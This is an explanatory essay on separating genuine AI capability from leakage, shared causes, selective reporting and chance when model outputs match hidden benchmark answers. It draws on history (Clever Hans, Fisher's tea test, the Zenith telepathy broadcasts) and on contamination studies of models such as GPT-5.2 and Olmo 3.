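# Ruling out shared-cause explanations when AI outputs match a hidden evaluation target

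## What a match with a hidden answer can and cannot show

Evaluators often measure what an AI system can do by setting it tasks whose answers they have and the system does not. The hidden target is the withheld answer, result or state. A match is an output that the scoring rule counts as agreeing with the target, and a benchmark score is usually the share of matches over a set of tasks. That share often does measure ability, as people assume, but an output can also match because of a lucky guess, a copy of the answer in the training data, or a document that both the test's author and the model drew on. Experimenters had the same problem with human subjects long before computers, and their main remedy, the random draw, also applies to language models.

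A case from early 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the reasons for a match. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and its solution must pass all of the grading tests, which it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose hidden tests needed a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one.

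### Five routes to the same match

Five explanations could account for this, and each has its own causal diagram, in which an arrow means "influences".

If the match is due to chance, no causal arrows link the target and the output, either directly or through a shared cause. The model happened to produce the same name. This could happen because programmers name things in predictable ways, and `edit_only` is a fairly natural label for an option.

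In leakage, the target influences the output because the answer itself reached the system during training or the test. Evaluators call it contamination when the answer was in the training data, even in reworded form. OpenAI found a lot of contamination in this benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for another Django task when given a fragment of the task's description, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did much the same for a third task, given only its identifier.

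A shared cause sends one arrow to the target and another to the output. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the `edit_only` task points this way, since it drew on Django's release notes and correctly placed the parameter in version 4.1. Django's developers decided to add `edit_only`; that decision shaped the tests, and it also shaped the release notes. A model could learn the name from the notes without ever meeting the tests or the repair. OpenAI files the case under contamination, which is fair as a practical verdict, but a search of the training data for the test code would have missed this route. (The reasoning does not prove that GPT-5.2 had never seen the repair as well.)

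Selection reverses the causal arrows of a shared cause, because the target and the output both influence the decision to report a match. Someone who runs thousands of trials and publishes only the hits will collect striking agreements even if target and output are unrelated. So will someone who decides what counts as agreement after reading the output. Causal modellers call a variable influenced by two others a collider, and looking only at cases selected by a collider can create a correlation that the full set lacks. Django's tests existed before GPT-5.2 ran, so nobody adjusted the scoring to fit the output, but OpenAI did choose the example because it was striking.

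The last explanation is capability, where one arrow runs from the question to the target and another from the question to the output. On this account, GPT-5.2 worked out from the bug report and the code that the repair needed such an option and what the repair's authors would call it.

The score is the same in all five cases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by reading the answer key beforehand. The paper also describes a shared cause that secrecy cannot remove. A private clinical genomics test written from published case reports is compromised from the day it is created if those reports are in the training data, even if no test item leaked.

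### Common causes and screening off

The capability diagram and the shared-cause diagram have the same shape, and that needs explaining before any control can make sense. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the general problem in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) presents it, two events A and B are positively correlated when they happen together more often than their separate probabilities would give:

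p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

Reichenbach's principle is that in such a case A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. If C is the whole explanation, it "screens off" A from B. Once we know whether C happened, learning about A tells us nothing more about B:

p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

The same equation holds when C is absent. Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted one night in ten, tainted food sickens each actor with probability 0.8, and each falls ill on other nights with probability 0.1. Both are then ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were unrelated. The correlation disappears when nights with tainted food and nights without it are considered separately.

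The principle concerns patterns over many cases, so it does not show that a common cause produced the result in any one case. Nor does every correlation in a set of records need a common cause to explain it. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of each fall in the same years. Benchmark scores and the amount of benchmark material online also both grow with time, so a correlation between them may not need a common cause either.

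Screening off does not show the direction of causation either. Suppose one web page accounts for all the agreement between a model and an answer key. The page may have copied the key before the model learned from it, which is leakage, or the key's author and the model may both have drawn on the page, which is a shared cause. The probabilities can be identical in both cases. The encyclopedia's supplement, *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, adds that an event can satisfy all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

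Suppose a test asks for 17 × 23, the answer key holds 391, and the model outputs 391. Neither the output nor the key caused the other, but they have a common cause in the question. Every honest correct answer has this structure, so an evaluator cannot rule out all common causes without also ruling out competence. The narrower aim is to establish "genuine capability", which means that the output depends on the target only through the legitimate task input. In Reichenbach's terms, the question should screen off the output from the target.

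Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues define prior access to information as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the claimed capability. Remembering Django's release notes is what a test of Django knowledge is meant to measure, but it is a shortcut in a test of the ability to repair unfamiliar code from a bug report. Harding and Sharadin (2024) address the broader philosophical question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, but Angulo and colleagues' definition is enough for interpreting a score.

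When the answer key is correct and fixed, each question always has the same target, so a model that works out its answers from the questions gives the same outputs as one that recites the key. Telling the two apart requires changing the target while keeping the question the same.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested models on picking which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Professional lexicographers reviewed 363 of the 4,917 items in a public benchmark and changed 211 labels. A model reciting the old labels should have lost points on those 211 items, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. It also could not have memorised the new labels, because they were created after its training cutoff, the date after which no data is supposed to have entered a model's training.

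The paper presents this as evidence, not proof, and the way items were selected makes that evidence weaker than the count alone suggests. An item reached the lexicographers only if a panel of models had disputed its old label, and GPT-5.5 took part in that selection. GPT-5.5 was therefore likely to appear to ignore the old labels on these items. For any of the 4,554 unreviewed items whose published label is right, a model would give the same output whether it read the sentence or recited the label.

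### How often unrelated choices agree

One can calculate the probability of a match by chance, but the calculation goes wrong more often than one might expect. If a person picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and a model tries to guess it, the nominal chance of a match is 1%.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the person picks the number i, and qᵢ the probability that the model outputs i. If the two choices are independent, both land on i with probability pᵢ × qᵢ. Adding up over all the numbers gives the match formula:

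P(match) = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Say the person picks a favourite number 20% of the time and the model outputs that same number 30% of the time. That number alone yields 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% matches. If both spread the rest of their choices evenly over the other 99 numbers, the total comes to about 6.6%. No information passed between them. With N options one can rewrite the formula to show where the surplus comes from:

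P(match) = 1/N + Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)(qᵢ − 1/N)

The second term is positive when the two parties tend to favour the same options and negative when they tend to favour different ones. It is zero if either party chooses every option equally often.

Neither people nor models choose numbers uniformly at random. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 1,770 people were asked for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9, and 28.4% chose 7. A model that always answered 7 would match those people 28.4% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if they chose uniformly. Ansari also computed the exact probabilities that 18 families of open models assign to each number when asked for a random one. For the range 1 to 30, one version of Google's Gemma 3 assigned 17 a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42.

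It is less clear how far models share people's favourite numbers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a poll of 200,000 people, who tended to choose numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, and an informal test in which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47 and 57, then 42 and 73. Ansari found that models' specific favourites match human data only for the range 1 to 10. Imitating human "random" numbers may therefore explain some but not all of the overlap. The formula depends only on the overlap, whatever its cause.

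*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum of products to compare two language models. It multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer option, adds the products for each question, and averages over the questions. It then corrects for a baseline, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

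A statistical test for leaks is unreliable if its baseline match rate is wrong. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is usually in this field that the model never saw the target. The false positive rate is the probability that the test reports exposure when there was none. Suppose an evaluator plays 100 independent rounds of the number game and declares a leak at four or more matches. If matches occur at the nominal 1%, the false positive rate is about 1.8%, which most people would accept. With the shared favourite number above, matches occur at 6.6%, and the test reports a leak in about 90% of runs even though the model never saw the target.

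Selection also inflates the rate. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems, tested whether 12 models do better on its original wording than on a paraphrase. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 percentage points higher on the original, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, which is statistically significant on its own. But 12 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 5%, produce at least one false positive 46% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, the o1-mini result was no longer significant.

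A surplus of matches also has to be distinguishable from chance before it can be interpreted. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports a positive gap for GPT-4.1 on 100 matched pairs of coding tasks, but both 95% intervals for the gap included zero. The paper concludes that this established neither exposure to the benchmark nor an inflated score. The result does not rule out a leak either, since a leak could be too small for the test to detect.

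### What a uniform draw repairs

An evaluator cannot make a model choose evenly, but can make the target do so. Let a fair random device pick the number from 1 to 100, independently of everything that could affect the model. Every pᵢ is now 1/100, and since the model's probabilities add up to 1,

P(match) = Σ (1/100) × qᵢ = (1/100) × Σ qᵢ = 1/100.

The match rate does not depend on the qᵢ. It is exactly 1% whether the model outputs 42 every time or copies human habits perfectly, so we can calculate it without knowing the model's training data. With a fresh draw for every round, the chance of a match is 1% regardless of earlier rounds. The 1.8% false positive rate in the example above therefore becomes exact up to rounding, even if the model's guesses follow a pattern.

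Both conditions in the proof matter. If the draw is independent but uneven, the match rate can rise, but never above the probability of the likeliest target, so an evaluator who knows the odds of the draw still has a ceiling. Without independence, there is no guarantee at all. For example, random digits printed in a book are useless for testing a model that has trained on the book, even if the digits are perfectly random. The proof requires independent randomness, meaning a draw that fixes the target or the question and that nothing in the model's history could have influenced or predicted.

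"The target or the question" covers two uses of the draw, and a match means opposite things in them.

*A random target with no legitimate route to it detects leaks.* A hidden dice roll, for example, cannot be worked out from the question, so the causal diagram has no arrows representing capability. The random draw also removes any arrows from a shared cause to the target. If the evaluator counts every trial and fixes the scoring rule in advance, selection is ruled out as well. If there are then too many matches to attribute to chance, either the target reached the system or the draw was not independent. The same logic underlies the ranking bound for canaries, the unique strings that data owners plant to recognise later training on their data. It also underlies answer keys with randomised entries, which limit the expected score of a system that has not seen the key.

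*A random question with a computed answer tests capability.* Suppose the evaluator draws two twelve-digit numbers at random, asks for their product, and computes the answer key afterwards. The draw determines the question, which determines both the key and the model's output. Matches are evidence of capability here because the training data could have contained only a tiny fraction of such products, so a model that gets them right must be using the question. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) builds on PICARD, a framework for testing AI agents that applies this idea to office-style work. PICARD randomises variables in the questions as well as the files and data the agent works on. The stated aim is to eliminate memorisation by ensuring that no model gets exactly the same test twice.

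Random questions rule out a memorised answer if the variables take enough values, but they do not rule out a memorised template. Angulo and colleagues point to models that score well on newly written word problems and then fail when someone renames the people, alters the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Random questions also do not stop an agent from finding the computed answer in a file during the test. A random target would expose that agent, but it cannot show that a model is good at anything.

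### How much a match is worth

The remaining step is to say how far a given match should move anyone's opinion. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | capability) / P(match | rival).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In Reichenbach's troupe example, the odds that the food is tainted are 1 to 9 before anyone falls ill. A double illness is 64% likely if the food is tainted and 1% likely if it is wholesome, so the ratio is 64. It is this high because a double illness is so unlikely with wholesome food. After a double illness, the odds that the food is tainted rise to 64 to 9, a probability of 0.877.

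The figures in this benchmark example are invented but plausible. A model correctly answers all ten multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A capable model is right 90% of the time, a guesser 25%, and a model that has memorised the key 95%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of capability over guessing by 3.6, so ten multiply them by about 366,000. Each correct answer multiplies the odds of capability over memorisation by 0.90/0.95, so ten multiply them by 0.58. More correct answers to questions of the same kind would further weaken the guessing hypothesis but still slightly favour memorisation over capability. If the evaluator instead draws the ten questions at random and computes the answers, a model that relies on memorisation can only guess, so ten correct answers favour capability over both guessing and memorisation by a factor of about 366,000.

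For `edit_only`, the ratio depends heavily on which explanations are compared. Suppose 5% of competent engineers, working only from the bug report and the old code, would choose that exact name, luck would produce it 0.1% of the time, and a model that had absorbed the release notes would use it 80% of the time. The match then favours capability over luck by 50 to 1, but favours the release notes over capability by 16 to 1. A memorised copy of the repair would make the match about as likely as the notes would, so the match does not help distinguish between them, and the case for the notes rests on what GPT-5.2 wrote while solving the task.

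## How experimenters learned to draw targets at random, 1904 to 1938

Two controls on hidden targets, keeping the answer from everyone near the subject and drawing the answer at random, are much older than language models. The best-known argument for the first comes from tests of a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans and the questioner who knew

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that seemed to read, spell, do sums and recognise musical notes, usually tapping out its answers with a hoof. Experts had looked for deliberate tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he described in *Clever Hans*.

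The main test required only a questioner who did not know the answer. Someone showed Hans a number card so that only he could see it, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that fatigue or unfamiliar conditions could not explain the failures.

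Pfungst then looked for how the answer reached the horse. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Questioners were leaking the answer during the test through involuntary head movements. They bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the answer, which stopped it. Pfungst found that anyone who made the same movements on purpose could control the horse's answers.

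No one the subject can observe may know the answer. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right, and the horse's keeper, who was present, turned out to know the weekdays for those four dates. Experimenters also need a rule for doubtful trials. With an earlier, smaller set of blinders, observers could not decide in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner. Including them puts the horse's score without sight of the questioner at about 53%, compared with 24% in the 25 tests where the observers were sure he had not seen the questioner.

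A subject's habits can match a target that nobody has leaked, and blinding the questioner does not prevent this. Hans tended to tap three times whatever the question, so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct answer of 3.

### Fisher's eight cups

Random draws keep the experimenter's habits from influencing the choice, and experimenters had used them since the 1880s. *The origin of randomization*, a statistician's history of the method, describes how the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow shuffled cards to decide whether the second of two weights would be slightly heavier or slightly lighter than the first. They accepted that shuffling would sometimes produce long runs of one kind. They thought preventing such runs would be worse, because a subject who knew the runs were limited could use that to guess the next weight.

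At about the same time, the French physician Charles Richet had one person draw a playing card and another guess its suit. The guessers were right 789 times in 2,927, against an expected 732. Pure guessing produces a deviation that large in about 1.5% of such series. According to the philosopher Ian Hacking, psychic researchers took up random draws so early because they had no theory of what might influence a guess, so they could not control the influences one by one. Evaluators of language models have much the same problem, because nobody can list everything a model has learned.

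The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the random draw alone makes the odds exact. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), first published in 1935, describes a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups with milk first and four with tea first, tells her there are four of each, and presents them in random order. She must sort them into the two groups.

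The lady could choose four of the eight cups in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways, counting different orders separately. Each set of four can be chosen in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible sets. A taster with no ability has a 1 in 70 chance (1.4%) of picking the right one. Sixteen other sets get three cups of each kind right, so the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 17 in 70, about 24%. Only a perfect score therefore meets the conventional 5% threshold. With six cups, even a perfect score has a 1 in 20 chance of happening by guessing. With twelve, the lady could misplace one cup of each kind and still pass, because the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is only 37 in 924.

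All this assumes that a taster without the ability chooses the right set once in 70 tries, which may not be true. Suppose every milk-first cup also contained sugar and the others had none. Anyone could then separate the two groups, and would label them correctly half the time, in 35 tries out of 70. Fisher thought it unrealistic to try to make the cups identical, because they will always differ a little in thickness, temperature and strength. Instead, he asked the reader to imagine that these differences are already fixed for each cup, and so determine how likely the lady is to choose each set. If the experimenter only then decides at random which four cups get the milk first, whatever set she chooses has exactly a 1 in 70 chance of being right. Her preferences don't affect that chance, just as the model's preferences didn't affect the result of the match formula when the target was uniform.

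A fair draw does not protect a test from differences introduced afterwards. Adding sugar to the milk-first cups after the draw would ruin the test. The same would happen if an evaluator drew a target at random and then worded the question differently depending on the result. Fisher allowed the experimenter to take the random order from dice, cards or a published table of random numbers, though the table would be unsafe with a language model trained on it.

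Fisher also warned that no single significant result establishes a phenomenon, and that failed attempts must be counted too. A taster with no ability who took the eight-cup test ten times would get two or more perfect scores less than 1% of the time, so two perfect scores in ten would be good evidence of ability. But if that taster reported only the best result, there would be a 13% chance that it was a perfect score.

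### A million guesses at fifteen targets

The Zenith Radio Company tried to test telepathy on a national audience in 1937. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes ten "senders" in a locked Chicago studio who concentrated on a sequence of symbols that a roulette wheel selected during the broadcast. The choices might be black or white, heads or tails, or circle or cross. Listeners wrote down the sequence they thought they had received and mailed it in. On 24 October the sequence was circle, cross, cross, circle, cross, and the majority's guess was right for each of the five symbols. Zenith's foundation later put the odds against coincidence for the whole series at 10¹⁹ to 1.

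The targets were random, and no leak was necessary to explain the matches. Louis Goodfellow, one of the two Northwestern University psychologists running the tests, realised after a few broadcasts that the audience's guesses were predictable. Nearly four-fifths of listeners chose heads first when the options were heads and tails. Without mentioning telepathy, Goodfellow then asked students, shoppers and business people to invent a sequence of five, and 78% began with heads. People also preferred sequences that looked well mixed. If H stands for the symbol that most listeners chose first and T for the other, the audience sent in HHTHT almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, and this hardly changed from week to week.

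Goodfellow's analysis appeared in 1938. The October sequence had begun with a circle, a popular choice, and continued in a popular pattern. On 21 November the wheel produced five circles and a cross, and the majority guessed wrong on four of the six. By Poundstone's count, ten of the fifteen sequences in the series were popular and five were unpopular. If the two kinds were equally likely, ten or more popular sequences would come up about 15% of the time, so the result is unremarkable.

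The first test had also included two trick transmissions. The announcer counted off seven, but during the third and seventh the senders were only counting to themselves. No listener wrote in to report that those two had contained no colour.

Time's *Radio* gives the totals as 572,873 correct guesses against 568,215 expected by chance, from about 1.25 million replies. The surplus is only 0.8%, but if the guesses were all independent, it would be more than eight standard deviations above chance, which gives odds as extreme as Zenith's. The guesses were not independent tests of telepathy, because the whole audience guessed at the same target on each broadcast.

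Suppose 100,000 listeners guess a single coin toss and 78% say heads. Either 78,000 or 22,000 of them will be right, and over many broadcasts the average will be 50% because the toss is fair. An analyst who treats the guesses as independent would expect 50,000 to be right, with a standard deviation of 158. The analyst would then wrongly see overwhelming evidence of telepathy whenever the coin landed heads, and equally strong evidence of "negative" telepathy whenever it landed tails. Drawing the target at random keeps the average match rate at chance, but the margin of error depends on how many targets the experimenter drew. Zenith had a million guesses but only fifteen sequences, and an evaluator who asks a model a thousand times about one hidden number has only one draw.

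Later work supports Goodfellow's explanation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, used the responses of 20,099 participants to test a model of how people invent random sequences. The model uses no information about what the senders were sending and assumes that people choose each symbol to keep the last few balanced. Except for strict alternation, which people avoided more than predicted, it reproduced the popularity ranking of the sequences almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

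### Students who sit together

Examiners face a related problem when two students give the same wrong answers. One may have copied from the other, or both may have learned the same mistakes by studying together, which would be a shared cause. Friends tend to sit together, so agreement between neighbours does not show which happened.

Levitt and Lin (2015), in *Catching Cheating Students*, found a way to separate them. In a 242-student science course at an American university, students had reported cheating in a midterm exam. Levitt and Lin compared every pair of students and found that those who sat side by side shared 1.1 more wrong answers than expected, when the average was only 2.34. For the final exam, students chose their seats as usual, expecting to stay in them. The organisers recorded the choices and then moved everyone to randomly assigned seats.

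Moving the students made it harder for pairs who had wanted to sit together to copy from each other, but it did not change what they had learned together. These pairs shared only 0.10 extra wrong answers (standard error 0.20). If joint study had caused the agreement in the midterm, the agreement should have continued in the final. The comparison assumes that similar pairs chose to sit together both times, and some students may have been more careful by the final because the professor had threatened to have the cheaters caught.

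Students whom the shuffle placed side by side shared 0.11 extra wrong answers, with a standard error of 0.19. This is harder to interpret, because the final also had two versions of the paper, with the questions in different orders, and four proctors instead of one. Any of these changes could have stopped copying between the new neighbours.

Shared right answers were weaker evidence of copying than shared wrong ones. Two students who know the subject will agree on the right answers without copying, whereas there are several ways to get a question wrong. The professor reported the six most suspicious pairs, and four of those twelve students confessed before the dean's office cancelled the hearing under pressure from parents.

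### ChatGPT guesses cards

*Testing Noetic Potential in Large Language Models* (Amorim Boyle, 2025) repeated the old card-guessing experiment with ChatGPT-4.1-mini. On each trial the model had to pick which of five face-down cards on a website called PsiArcade hid a picture. The experimenter pasted a prompt into the chat app on a phone, read the model's answer, clicked that card on a laptop and entered the result in a spreadsheet. The experimenter then told the model whether its answer was right and, if not, which card was correct. The model scored 32 hits in 100 trials, against 20 expected by chance (p = .005).

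Amorim Boyle treats this as tentative support for theories in which machines might gain access to information about the future, but also lists several ordinary explanations. The article prints all 100 trials, so readers can test Goodfellow's explanation for themselves. The counts are:

| Card | Model's picks | Targets | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| 3 | 23 | 23 | 10 |
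| 4 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 24 | 8 |

Multiplying the number of times the model picked each card by the number of times that card was the target, adding the products and dividing by 100 gives 19.86 expected hits. The model's tendency to pick some cards more than others therefore explains none of the surplus. It picked card 1 more often than most, but card 1 was the target least often.

Shared habits about order don't explain the hits any better. Like Zenith's listeners, the model avoided repetition, and it never picked the same card twice in a row. But the targets repeated in 23 of 99 transitions, slightly more than the 19.8 expected from a fair draw, so the website and the model did not share that habit. The model also never picked the card that had just been the target, so it missed on all 23 repeats. Choosing at random on each trial, with equal odds, among the cards that were neither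 the previous target nor the model's actual previous pick would have produced about 19.4 hits in all.

That leaves errors in handling, a predictable generator, selective reporting and chance.

The experimenter copied every answer by hand from the phone to the laptop and the spreadsheet. According to the article, the server chose the target only after the click. If so, the experimenter could not have cued the model as Hans's questioners cued the horse, and clicking the wrong card could not have raised the hit rate. Mistakes after the target appeared could have raised it, for example if the experimenter misremembered the model's pick or left out a trial. Double entry in the spreadsheet would catch typing errors but not errors made before the first entry. Software that sends the prompts and records each pick before the server draws the target would prevent all of these errors.

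PsiArcade does not publish its random number generator. The draws are apparently pseudo-random, meaning that a formula computes them from a starting value, and anyone who worked out the formula and its current state could predict the next card. The model had every earlier target to work from, because it received feedback. The table gives little evidence that the model predicted cards this way. The uneven target counts are well within what a fair draw produces (p ≈ .28), and Amorim Boyle found no sign that the model improved with practice. But 100 draws are too few to reveal a subtle pattern. Ruling one out requires a documented generator that is secure against prediction, or a public source of random seeds.

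Selective reporting is harder to assess from the table, because it concerns sessions and decisions that may not have been recorded. The statistician Utts (1995) concluded in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning* that psychic abilities are real. Critics dispute this, but the report's rules for experiments are sound, and they include fixing the number of trials, the reasons for excluding data and the analysis before starting. Amorim Boyle filed no such plan. The stopping point mattered, since the model had 22 hits after 80 trials, which is not significant at the 5% level, and then scored 10 in the last 20. Nothing in the article suggests that the experimenter stopped at a convenient moment or discarded other sessions. A public plan filed in advance, with a commitment to report every session, would have settled whether either happened.

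Chance is the simplest explanation left. If 200 people ran this experiment with a perfect generator, about one of them would get a result at least this far from 20 hits, and Amorim Boyle mentions that others have already tried similar demonstrations with ChatGPT. Even if we choose the hypothesis to fit the data, with a true hit rate of exactly 32%, the likelihood ratio against chance is only about 54. A predictable generator or a recording error that raised the hit rate to 32% would have the same ratio, so the score doesn't favor precognition over either of them. Amorim Boyle recommends at least 1,000 trials in any repeat. A true hit rate of 32% would then produce about 320 hits, compared with about 200 by chance, with a standard deviation of 13.

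## Searching the training data for the test, from 2019

Pfungst could keep the answer from Hans by choosing a questioner who did not know it. Developers of language models cannot withhold answers as easily, because most training data comes from the web, where people post benchmarks, copy them and discuss the answers. Their first control was to search the training data for the test, then delete any matches or at least score those questions separately.

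### Matching runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 measured the share of 8-grams in several common test sets that also occurred in the model's training data, and found an average of 3.2%. The company's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used n-grams of up to 13 words, and many developers have since copied the method.

The evaluator converts a test question to lowercase, removes the punctuation, and lists every run of 13 consecutive words, so a 16-word question yields four 13-grams. The evaluator looks up each one in an index of the training data and marks the question as "dirty" if any of them appears there. The evaluator then compares the model's score on the whole test with its score on the clean questions alone. A much lower clean score suggests that contamination inflated the total, although the dirty questions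 may have been easier.

OpenAI had meant to delete the overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much, so it had to rely on the comparison. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the check flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 percentage points lower on the rest. On three reading-comprehension tests, it flagged more than 90%. In every overlap OpenAI inspected from those three tests, the training data contained the passage but not the questions about it. The test writers and OpenAI had drawn on the same public text, so these overlaps came from a shared cause, not a leak of the answers.

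Rewording easily defeats the check. For example, the 16-word sentence "A train leaves the station at noon and travels 60 miles per hour for three hours" has four 13-word windows, and all of them contain "noon". A copy with "midday" instead produces no match, although the problem is the same. In a longer text, changing every thirteenth word is enough. A shorter window would catch more rewordings, but it would also flag ordinary phrases that thousands of unrelated documents share.

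### Marker strings

A marker in a benchmark's files can make the search easier. The files of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, include a sentence asking that the data never appear in training corpora, followed by a long identifier that occurs nowhere else. A developer can search for that identifier and drop every file that contains it, without comparing any questions.

This works only if the developer runs the search and acts on it. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data anyway, and left the benchmark out of its reported results. The marker also protects the file and not the question. Someone who pastes a question into a forum post usually leaves the marker behind, and so does a program that rewrites questions to make new training data, so even a developer who filters conscientiously may train on the copies. (A marker drawn at random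 can also serve as statistical evidence of exposure.)

### Searching Olmo 3 by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched training data for the copies of test items that word matching misses. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition covers paraphrases as well as more general problems with the same solution.

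The researchers chose Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because the search needed a model with public training data. They took a random 1% of its pretraining text and all the data from the later stages, in which developers train a model to follow instructions. An embedding model converted each chunk of text and each test item into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. For each test item, the researchers kept the most similar 0.1% of each training dataset and passed 100 of those candidates to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether they were duplicates of the item. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had judged to be duplicates.

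Every task in MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions (78% in the February version of the paper). One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function whose comments describe taking "a list that may contain other lists" and returning a flattened one. The task and the training passage never share more than two words in a row.

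GPT-3's 13-gram check removed 6.09% of the duplicate pairs they found for CodeForces and 0.10% for MBPP. Together, all the published and standard methods they tried removed 10.87% and 0.57%. These percentages are low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for overlapping text, so the remaining duplicates were mostly ones that such filters miss.

The CodeForces figure is less secure than the MBPP one. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that Gemini 3 Flash had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A problem counts as contaminated if even one of its 100 candidates passes, so if 1.4% of non-duplicates had passed both rounds of judging, 76% of problems would have had at least one false duplicate. Counting only the closest match largely avoids this and gives contamination rates of 28% for CodeForces and about 90% for MBPP. Other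 errors lower the figures, because the first judge missed 30% of one class of CodeForces duplicates and 99% of the pretraining text went unsearched.

The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported a ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. They have since corrected the error, which a plain n-gram search of that dataset would have caught.

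### What training on duplicates does to a score

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a model's score, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on copies of one half, and tested it on both halves. Some runs used exact copies and others used reworded ones, all with worked solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used only the 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects, from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as long stories. Each of the three benchmarks had a related benchmark as a control.

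| Benchmark and control | Extra training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Reworded, several clues changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
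| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

Scores on MuSR rose by 22 points, as much on mysteries the model had never seen as on those it had. Training on texts that were similar to MuSR problems but not duplicates changed the score by less than 3 points. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases hardly helped and a heavier rewording lowered the score to about 28%, so the effect is not universal.

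These runs used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain, so the researchers also tried a rate based on their search. They estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP task. They then added four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries to a set of 10,000 ordinary examples and trained three models on it for ten passes. On the other 125 mysteries, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than models trained on the clean set. An earlier abstract had put these gains at 13 to 19 points. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% halfway through training to 51.0% at the end.

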